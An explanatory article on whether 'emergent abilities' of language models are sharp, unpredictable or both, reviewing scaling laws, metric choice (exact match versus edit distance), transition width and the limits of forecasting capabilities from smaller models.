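# Sharpness and unpredictability as separate criteria for emergent abilities in language models

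## How "emergent ability" came to mean both sudden and unforeseen

Developers have improved large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, largely by making them bigger. Around 2020, researchers noticed that large models could do some things, such as adding three-digit numbers, that smaller models of the same design could hardly do. They came to call such abilities emergent. The word soon implied both that performance stays flat as models grow and then shoots up, and that nobody who had tested only the small models could have forecast how the large one would perform. These are different properties, but much of the writing on emergent abilities treats them as one.

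### Scale, loss and scores

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities. They start out random, and training adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the text in its training data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters; the smallest model they trained for comparison had 125 million. A model's scale is commonly measured by its parameter count or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes.

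Loss measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Averaging over a large body of text gives one figure for the whole model. This figure falls with scale in a very regular way, and a formula that relates the two is a scaling law. The usual formula is a power law:

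L(N) = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in N would cut the loss by about a fifth, whether from 10 million parameters to 100 million or from 10 billion to 100 billion. This regularity lets a developer fit the formula to cheap small models and predict the loss of an expensive large one.

A language model's loss does not show whether the model can do a particular task, such as addition, so researchers use benchmark tasks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. Exact match, for instance, gives one point for a fully correct answer and none otherwise. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, as Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues did with DeepMind's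 Gopher model in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The score expected from blind guessing is the chance level, which is 25% with four options, and a score close to it is no evidence of ability. A plot of the score on one task against scale is a scaling curve.

### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

Scaling curves for single tasks turned out to be less orderly than scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives an early example. The researchers asked GPT-3 models of various sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, but the answers changed qualitatively. Tiny models gave the right name no significant probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger models got both right.

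Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made a general thesis of this contrast. Writing in February 2022 at the AI company Anthropic, they attributed four distinguishing features to large generative models:

- General performance, meaning loss on a broad body of text, improves smoothly and predictably when developers scale up parameters, data and compute in the right proportions.
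- Performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly".
- Inputs are open-ended, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to type the prompt that draws it out. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic at all.
- Outputs are open-ended too. Even with the model, the topic and the input fixed, it is hard to say beforehand what the model will write.

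Ganguli and colleagues counted one of these features as predictable and three as unpredictable. They thought the combination mattered for policy because predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so companies keep building them, while the other features make the consequences of releasing them hard to foresee. But "unpredictable" covers several kinds of ignorance here. Not knowing what an existing model will write, or which prompts it can handle, is different from not knowing what a larger model will be able to do. Of the three unpredictable features, only the one about specific tasks concerns the step from small models to large ones, and it is the one later writers discussed as emergence.

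Ganguli and colleagues argue that a specific ability can change abruptly while a model's overall loss changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny slice of everything the model predicts. They compare this with the weather, where a single day is less predictable than a seasonal average because individual points vary more than broad averages do. The point about averages is sound, since if a hundred tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different scale, the average score climbs one point at a time. Smooth loss therefore does not rule out abrupt abilities. However, Ganguli and colleagues use the weather comparison to explain abruptness, although daily weather illustrates poor predictability. They say it is not clear when or why specific abilities jump.

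Their evidence is three scaling curves. The arithmetic curve comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on 2,000 addition problems with numbers below 1,000. They used few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples (here 50) before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Only exact sums counted as correct. Accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorization does not explain the 80%, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000.

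The curve for language understanding comes from Gopher's scores on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as history, law and mathematics, where random guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Rae and colleagues trained six sizes of Gopher, the second largest of which has 7.1 billion parameters. GPT-3 shows a similar but smaller rise.

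The programming case comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which tested Google's language models on short Python tasks that entry-level programmers can solve. Each model wrote 80 programs per task, and the researchers ran every program against three tests. Ganguli and colleagues report that the share of programs that pass rises from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. This is the weakest of the three cases, because the rise is only seven percentage points and Austin and colleagues raised the largest model's score by almost as much, from 10.2% to 16.8%, by putting three solved examples in the prompt instead of none. They also measured the share of tasks that at least one of the 80 programs solves, which increases linearly with the logarithm of model size,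 to about 60%. They found this measure quite predictable, and the share of passing programs less so.

The three curves are evidence of abruptness, but readers have to infer unpredictability from their shape. Ganguli and colleagues gave no forecast, such as a formula fitted to the small models' scores and extended to the large model, that could be compared with the large model's actual scores.

The vocabulary from 2022 is still in use, but the models it was used to describe are outdated. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 models failed almost every three-digit sum.

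### A definition and its "thus"

Several papers had already used the word emergence for such jumps when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave it its lasting definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept from physics to sociology, their paper has been cited more than 5,500 times. Wei and colleagues start from the idea, in the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", that quantitative changes in a system can bring qualitative changes in its behaviour. They then give a narrower definition, which counts abilities as emergent when they are "not present in smaller models" but larger ones have them. In the next sentence of their abstract, they use "thus" to conclude that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models".

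The definition before "thus" compares small models with large ones, while the conclusion after it is about what someone could have predicted from the small ones. It is far from obvious that the conclusion follows from the definition.

The definition also depends on what counts as "present", which in practice Wei and colleagues take to mean scoring well above chance. Their typical scaling curve stays near random until some threshold of scale, then rises substantially above it, a change they call a "phase transition", borrowing the term from physics. So they date three-digit addition and subtraction to the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, although that model got only 8.4% of the additions right. They date four- and five-digit sums to the model with 175 billion. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla failed at every size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two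 sentences. Only Google's PaLM succeeded, at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues plot most of these curves against training compute, but they grant that no single measure captures scale. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train.

They also call emergent abilities unpredictable in another sense. Nobody explicitly included the tasks in training, so nobody knows the full list of what a model can do. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that several papers define an ability as emergent simply because the model had no explicit training for it, with legal reasoning as one example. This definition doesn't require comparing models of different sizes.

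The one-line definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points this out and calls the definition incomplete, because Wei and colleagues clearly do not regard abilities that arise gradually as emergent, and they assert elsewhere that emergent abilities are unpredictable. The explainer gives the example of professional basketball players, who can do things on the court that they could not do at age five. These abilities were absent and are now present, but the players acquired them through years of small gains.

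GPT-3's results include a case of this kind. The table compares the model's few-shot performance on three-digit addition and on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, using figures from Brown and colleagues.

| Parameters | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 32.1% |
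| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 71.2% |

Wei and colleagues mention GPT-3's TriviaQA result among abilities that are "not necessarily emergent", because the scaling curves are smooth and predictable. Under the one-line definition alone, one might say that the ability to answer trivia questions is emergent, since the smallest model lacks it and the largest has it. Wei and colleagues don't respond that 7% is already above chance and that the ability was therefore there from the start. Because they cite both smoothness and predictability, it is unclear which one disqualifies TriviaQA, or whether a smooth curve that nobody had managed to predict would count as emergent.

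Later authors have mostly restored the missing words, often as a pair. CSET's own explanation uses "suddenly and unpredictably", and *Large Language Models and Emergence* has "sudden, unexpected". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says Wei and colleagues' definition gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent, but then merges the two properties by defining unpredictable abilities as those that suddenly improve with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, includes only suddenness in its definition and adds that it is contested.

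The dispute began with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). The paper quotes Wei and colleagues on extrapolation and Ganguli and colleagues on abruptness, and draws "two defining properties" from the quotations. Sharpness means that an ability passes "seemingly instantaneously from not present to present", and unpredictability means that the transition occurs "at seemingly unforeseeable model scales". Defined this way, the properties are distinct, because sharpness depends on how much scale lies between failure and success, while unpredictability depends on whether anyone could have said where success would come.

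Schaeffer and colleagues keep sharpness and unpredictability separate for less than a page. They then dispute that a model's outputs undergo "sharp and unpredictable changes", and from that point they treat the two properties as one. They argue that the researcher's choice of metric produces the appearance of emergence, and that under other metrics the same outputs show "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement. They class every curve they discuss as either sharp and unpredictable or smooth and predictable. This leaves out a curve that rises sharply exactly where a forecaster said it would, and one that rises gradually to a score nobody foresaw.

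## Sharpness: how abrupt a change in performance is

An ability that passes "seemingly instantaneously" from absent to present, as Schaeffer and colleagues put it, could have a scaling curve with one of three shapes. The first is a true discontinuity, where the score jumps from one value to another without taking any value in between, however small the increase in scale. The second is a steep but continuous rise, where the score passes through all the values in between within a small range of scale. The third is a flat stretch followed by a rise, where the score stays at chance up to a threshold scale and improves from there, perhaps slowly.

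Testing a finite number of models can neither establish nor rule out a discontinuity. Each model supplies one point, and both a continuous curve and one with a jump can be drawn through any finite set of points at different scales. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 8.4% at 13 billion parameters and 80.4% at 175 billion, with no model in between. These figures show only that accuracy rose by 72 percentage points while scale grew by a factor of about 13. They fit a jump at 100 billion parameters as well as a steady climb across the whole gap. Training more models inside the gap would narrow the interval where a jump could lie, but some interval would always remain.

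In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post from the year after the 2022 paper that defined the term, Jason Wei more or less gives up the claim that performance jumps discontinuously. Critics had pointed out that if a model with 1,000,001 parameters scores 90%, one with 1,000,000 is unlikely to score 50%. Wei calls this reasonable in theory and falls back on a weaker claim, that performance stays flat below some threshold and starts to increase above it.

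A flat stretch followed by a rise need not be steep anywhere. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the shape down as a formula, with the model's loss in place of its size:

performance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

Zero stands for the score of random guessing, η is the threshold, and f grows as the loss falls. The formula doesn't specify how fast f grows. A score could stay at zero up to 10 billion parameters and then gain a third of its final value with every tenfold increase in parameters. It would have a clear threshold but would still be rising at a trillion parameters.

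We can be certain of a discontinuity only in the metric itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case, in which a benchmark score is 1 if some underlying quantity exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The score jumps even when the quantity grows gradually. This follows from the metric's definition and doesn't require testing any models. A single multiple-choice question works this way, since the model's answer becomes correct as soon as the right option is more probable than the others. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average can still rise gradually if the model starts getting them right at different scales.

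### Transition width

Transition width measures how sharp a change in performance is. It is the factor by which scale must grow for performance to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise, so a smaller factor means a sharper curve. The convention of leaving out the first and last tenth is useful because many curves approach their floor and ceiling so slowly that they never quite reach them.

The following curve, for an imaginary task, will serve as an example:

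y = 1/(1 + exp(−6(x − 10.5)))

Here y is the score, from 0 to 1, and x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, so x = 10 means 10 billion parameters. The score reaches 0.5 at x = 10.5, or about 32 billion parameters. It equals 0.9 where exp(−6(x − 10.5)) = 1/9, which is at x = 10.5 + (ln 9)/6, and by symmetry it equals 0.1 at x = 10.5 − (ln 9)/6. These points are 2(ln 9)/6, or about 0.73, apart, so the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the number of parameters grows by a factor of 10^0.73, or about 5.4, from roughly 14 billion to 73 billion.

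This curve is continuous everywhere and never perfectly flat. At 1 billion parameters the score is 0.01%, at 10 billion it is 4.7%, and at 100 billion it is 95.3%. Most people who saw only those three scores would probably call the ability emergent. The slow climb over three tenfolds described above also starts late, but it lacks this curve's narrow transition. Its transition width is 2.4 tenfolds, a factor of about 250.

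The main difficulty with transition width is that measuring it requires knowing where performance levels off and knowing the scores between the tested models well enough to locate the 10% and 90% points. GPT-3's addition scores don't provide either piece of information.

### Breakthroughness and linearity

Another approach needs nothing except the measured scores. It comes from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models. Its creators proposed two indicators, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate as follows. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores on one task, in order from the smallest model to the largest. Then

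I(y) = sign(argmax y − argmin y) × (max y − min y)

Linearity = I(y) / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Breakthroughness = I(y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

I(y) is the difference between the best and worst scores, made negative if the best score comes from the smaller of the two models. Both formulas divide I(y) by the typical size of the step in score between neighbouring models. Linearity uses the mean of the squared steps to set that typical size, and breakthroughness uses their median. One large jump among many small steps raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so the curve has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

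Sharpness can differ widely between tasks, as GPT-3's scores on addition and on the trivia test TriviaQA show. The scores cover eight model sizes, and so seven steps from one size to the next.

| | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise (percentage points) | 80.25 | 64.2 |
| Root of the mean squared step | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Root of the median squared step | 0.25 | 9.3 |
| Linearity | 2.9 | 6.7 |
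| Breakthroughness | 321 | 6.9 |

If all seven steps were equal, both indicators would be exactly 7, and TriviaQA's values are close to that. For a curve that never falls, linearity is lowest when the whole rise happens in one step. That minimum is √7, or about 2.6, and addition is close to it.

The breakthroughness of 321 is not very reliable. It depends on a median step of a quarter of a percentage point, which is five problems on a test of 2,000, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size between two equally bad models. With a median step of 0.1 points, breakthroughness would have been about 800, and with a median step of zero, it would have been undefined. So once a curve has a long flat stretch, the exact value mostly reflects how noisy that stretch is. The formula also uses only the order of the model sizes, so the result depends on which sizes somebody chose to test.

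### How a smooth loss can give an abrupt score

Schaeffer and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show that an abrupt curve can come from gradual improvement. They start from the usual power law, in which the loss per token on the task is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. They use the power law only for illustration and don't require it to hold exactly.

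The next step turns loss into accuracy. Since the loss on a token is −log of the probability that the model gave it, the probability of producing the right token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which approaches 1 as N grows.

Finally, the researcher picks a metric. Suppose the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, so that every token has to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent and use the formula as an approximation. An alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It is roughly L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare like this:

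| Per-token accuracy p | Exact match p⁵ | Expected edit distance 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

If token errors are independent, a model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3% under exact match on a five-token answer. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to that score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each increase lowers the expected edit distance by one token.

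In this model, the transition is equally wide under exact match and edit distance, provided edit distance is measured over its full range from L wrong tokens to none. Exact match reaches 10% where L(N/c)^α is 2.30 and 90% where it is 0.105. These two values differ by a factor of 22 whatever L is, so the transition width is 22^(1/|α|) for answers of any length. Longer answers move the exact-match curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. A researcher with a fixed range of models therefore sees a longer flat stretch at the start and more of the steep part among the largest models.

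The formula also shows how quickly the loss has to fall for the model to resemble the published curves. With α = −1, the transition takes a 22-fold increase in parameters. With α = −0.1, it takes a roughly 25-trillion-fold increase, which is not abrupt. To fit the transition into a hundredfold range, α has to be about −0.67 or steeper. Smooth improvement can therefore produce an apparent jump, but under a power law this happens only when the loss on the task itself falls quite fast.

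With other starting curves, exact match does sharpen the transition. If per-token accuracy followed the example curve, whose transition width is 5.4, exact match on five tokens would have a width of about 3.6, and the midpoint would move from 32 billion parameters to 66 billion.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Under exact match, the curves for answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the curves became gradual. This is good evidence that the smaller models were getting closer to the right answers while their exact-match scores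 barely moved. It is weaker evidence of smoothness, because four points are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a leap, and the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26.

They also suspected that small tests partly caused the flat stretch. A test with 2,000 questions can't measure a success rate much below 1 in 2,000. In the model above, a per-token accuracy of 0.2 gives an exact-match rate of about 1 in 3,000 on five tokens, which will often appear as zero on such a test. When they generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

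Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took this much further by collecting more answers to each question instead of adding questions. They let a model try each question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divided the successes by the attempts. Small models that an ordinary test would score at zero had success rates of about 1 in 100,000, and the rates increased steadily with model size. Whether performance looks flat therefore depends on the resolution of the test. Finer measurement does not change the transition width, however, because the transition begins at 10%, and even a hundredfold improvement from 0.001% to 0.1% falls below that point.

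For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to rely on published results. They computed breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, across BIG-bench and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. They also found that more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities annotated by hand by Wei fell under two metrics: exact string match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability. That figure depends partly on how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, so it doesn't show by itself that the metrics cause the jumps.

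A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answers. The jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff they chose, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

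Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim about how many of the published jumps metric choice explains. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that it is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei replies that exact match is often what users need. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit wouldn't help to test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. This reply is compatible with the explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues, in which p^L accounts for both the jump in exact match and its absence under edit distance. But it does mean that the exact-match curve is worth studying, and that curve remains sharp however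 gradual the edit-distance curve is.

Wei also denies that changing the metric always removes the jumps. In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues plotted three BIG-bench tasks under every metric the benchmark offered, and performance jumped under all of them. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for stretches of text that the answer shares with a reference answer. This evidence is not decisive, because partial credit need not be proportional to the number of correct tokens. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%, and BLEU behaved similarly.

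The loss on the correct answer is a better test, since it has no cutoff and doesn't multiply probabilities. Wei and colleagues measured it for six tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps. In all six, the loss was already improving among the small models whose scores were near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. On the three tasks that require a written answer, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow", or kink, where the score began to rise sharply. Wei describes the kink as large for one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Neither the length of the answer nor a threshold in the metric can produce such a kink. If it is real, the loss on that task doesn't follow the single smooth law that Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their model.

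Du and colleagues collected more data points by training over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and testing the larger ones repeatedly during training. On the exam benchmark MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the model's overall loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. The same threshold appeared when they used a continuous metric, the probability of the correct option. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. These results are strong evidence for a flat stretch that no change of metric removes, but hardly any evidence for a steep rise, because the climb after the threshold was gradual.

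Performance can rise steeply within a single training run even under a continuous metric. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 143,000 training steps. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. This shows that learning itself is sometimes abrupt, but it can't settle what happens on a benchmark as models grow, because each curve tracks a fixed-size model on a single prompt over training time, and the models are tiny by current standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that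 the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps and not others, which seems right.

### The horizontal axis

Critics have also attributed the apparent sharpness to the logarithmic axis on which researchers usually plot scale. Wei redrew an arithmetic curve with a linear axis and reports that the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remains, though it is harder to read. Wei argues that a logarithmic axis is appropriate because developers increase model size by multiples. The three PaLM models, for instance, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, growing about eightfold at each step.

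A linear axis doesn't flatten the rise, as Wei says, but how steep the rise looks depends on where the axis ends. The example curve's transition covers about 60 billion parameters, which is 60% of a linear axis that ends at 100 billion but 6% of one that ends at a trillion. Transition width is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on where the axis ends.

The width still depends on what the axis measures. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Every GPT-3 model saw 300 billion tokens, so a tenfold increase in parameters was also a tenfold increase in compute. Hu and colleagues instead trained their models on up to 20 tokens per parameter, which makes compute grow with the square of the parameter count. If the example curve came from models trained this way, its width of 5.4 in parameters would be about 29 in compute, for the same models and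 scores. Respacing the axis can turn any continuous, steadily rising curve into a straight line. Only a true discontinuity would remain under every respacing, and measurements can't establish that a curve has one.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears emergent under a binary metric but changes continuously under a finer one. An ability has a separate curve for each combination of metric and axis, and some of these curves are sharper than others. For sharpness, the question therefore wrongly assumes that the ability has only one curve.

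Even for the same task, metric and axis, sharpness can depend on how the results of different training runs are summarized, because training is partly random. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds (random starting points) for each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss. As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. A curve through typical runs would therefore be sharper than a curve through averages.

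Once these choices are fixed, sharpness is a property of the resulting curve. The example curve has a transition width of 5.4 even if someone knew in advance exactly where the rise would come.

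## Unpredictability: failure to forecast from smaller models

A scaling curve can't be unpredictable on its own. Somebody has to try to predict part of it, using some information and some method, and miss. Unpredictability is therefore a relation with five places:

- the target, which is what somebody tries to forecast, such as GPT-3's score on three-digit addition at 175 billion parameters;
- the data, such as the scores of all the smaller models;
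- the method, which is a rule for turning the data into a forecast;
- the largest error that still counts as a success;
- the distance, meaning how many times larger the target model is than the largest model in the data.

Let y be the true value of the target, D the data, M the method and ε the largest acceptable error. Given these choices, the target is unpredictable if

|M(D) − y| > ε

The distance is N\*/N, where N\* is the size of the target model and N the size of the largest model in the data.

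Writers on emergence usually leave part of the claim of unpredictability unspecified. Wei and colleagues originally claimed that emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This specifies the data and roughly the method, but not how large an error counts as failure or how far the extrapolation must reach. In the later blog post, Wei writes only that emergence is "not easily predicted" in this way. For Schaeffer and colleagues, the scale at which an ability appears is what seems unforeseeable, whereas extrapolating performance predicts a score.

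GPT-3's results show how much the blanks matter. The forecasts in this table are deliberately simple. Each extends a straight line through the scores of the two largest models in the data, with parameter count on a logarithmic axis.

| Task | Largest model in the data | Target model | Distance | Forecast | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 7.4 |
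| Addition | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 26 | 1.4% | 80.4% | 79.0 |
| Addition | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 | 37.8% | 80.4% | 42.6 |
| TriviaQA | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 | 58.4% | 57.5% | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 26 | 85.0% | 71.2% | 13.8 |
| TriviaQA | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 | 80.6% | 71.2% | 9.4 |

This method predicts the addition score at 13 billion parameters if an error of up to 10 points is acceptable, but not if the limit is 5. The unit of error also matters, because a miss of 7.4 points is also a miss by a factor of eight. On TriviaQA, which Wei and colleagues cite as a predictable case, the method misses by more than 10 points when the data stop at 6.7 billion parameters, and by just under 10 when they include the 13-billion model. Other methods would give different forecasts, but the straight line's error for addition at 175 billion parameters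 is too large under any sensible limit.

### Four possible targets

A forecast that language models will learn to add three-digit numbers might mean that they will do so at some scale, or at a particular scale, or that a particular model will get a certain share of the sums right. One of these forecasts can succeed while another fails. Some abilities have no forecast at all because nobody has thought of testing them.

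A forecast that an ability will appear at some scale is nearly impossible to refute, because a larger model might succeed even if every model so far has failed. The forecast becomes testable only if it includes an upper limit, such as "by a trillion parameters", which makes it partly a forecast about scale.

Knowing the scale at which an ability will suddenly appear makes a practical difference. In May 2023, Matthew Barnett posted the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong, where one commenter compared two claims about hacking. The first is that language models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10^28 FLOPs of training compute. The second is that they will suddenly do so at some level of compute that nobody can predict. The commenter would worry much more about the second, presumably because nobody could then prepare in time.

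A small error in forecasting the scale at which a model's score rises can cause a large error in the predicted score. The imaginary example curve from the discussion of sharpness reaches 50% at 32 billion parameters. A forecaster who gets the curve's shape exactly right but puts the midpoint at 64 billion is wrong about scale by a factor of two. They would predict a score of 14% for the model with 32 billion parameters, 36 points too low, but would be almost exactly right for a model with a trillion parameters.

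CSET points out that we can't predict capabilities we didn't think to measure. Without a test, there is no target to forecast and so no error to compute. This limits foresight, but it has little to do with extrapolation. If somebody later writes a test and runs it on the smaller models, the ability becomes a target like any other, and it may turn out to be easy to predict.

Some abilities are familiar but take so much work to measure that there are hardly any data. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. Developing and running these trials took almost a year after the release of GPT-4, so repeating them on models of many sizes to obtain a scaling curve is impractical. Data on existing models can also go out of date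 without any new training. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, can greatly improve its mathematics, so a forecast based on scores without it starts from numbers that are too low.

Scaling laws let developers forecast loss from scale quite well, but to forecast an ability this way, developers must also know how the ability depends on loss, which scaling laws don't cover. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected to relying on loss forecasts by quoting the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had imagined questioning someone who makes them. The forecaster can extend the line on the graph, but can't say how low the loss must go before a model can hack computers, or which ability will come next. Du and colleagues, who define emergence in terms of loss instead of model size, agree that simple extrapolation can't predict all of a model's abilities.

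The gap between loss and abilities has recently become a policy question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on behalf of OpenAI that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is loss on an exponential scale, and use it in shared safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested using perplexity to set limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but they did not say where the first limit should be, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points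 out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Even without this problem, choosing a sensible limit would require knowing which abilities appear at which perplexity. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody on Earth had predicted this. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, a forecast that doesn't name any specific ability.

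### "Nobody predicted it" and "nobody could have"

Yudkowsky's remark is about what people did, so it would be true even if the forecasts had been easy and nobody had bothered to make them. One could check such a claim by looking for forecasts written before the models existed.

The claim that nobody could have predicted an ability is much stronger than the claim that particular forecasts failed, since it means that every method would have failed on the data available at the time. A list of failed methods can't establish this, because an untried method might work. A single successful method would refute it, provided that the forecaster chose the method without using the larger model's results.

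One correct guess does not show that someone had a method for forecasting a model's performance from smaller models. If a hundred people each pick a different whole number from 1 to 100 as GPT-3's percentage on addition, one of them will be within a point of the truth, but that person has no method we could use for the next model. A method that works repeatedly, on several tasks or several generations of models, is better evidence of foresight.

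Taken literally, the stronger claim is also true of every task, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of scores, and they can take any value after the last one. By that standard, nobody could have predicted GPT-3's score on TriviaQA either. The claim is worth discussing only if it compares methods across tasks, for instance if it means that the methods that forecast scores well on most tasks fail on this one.

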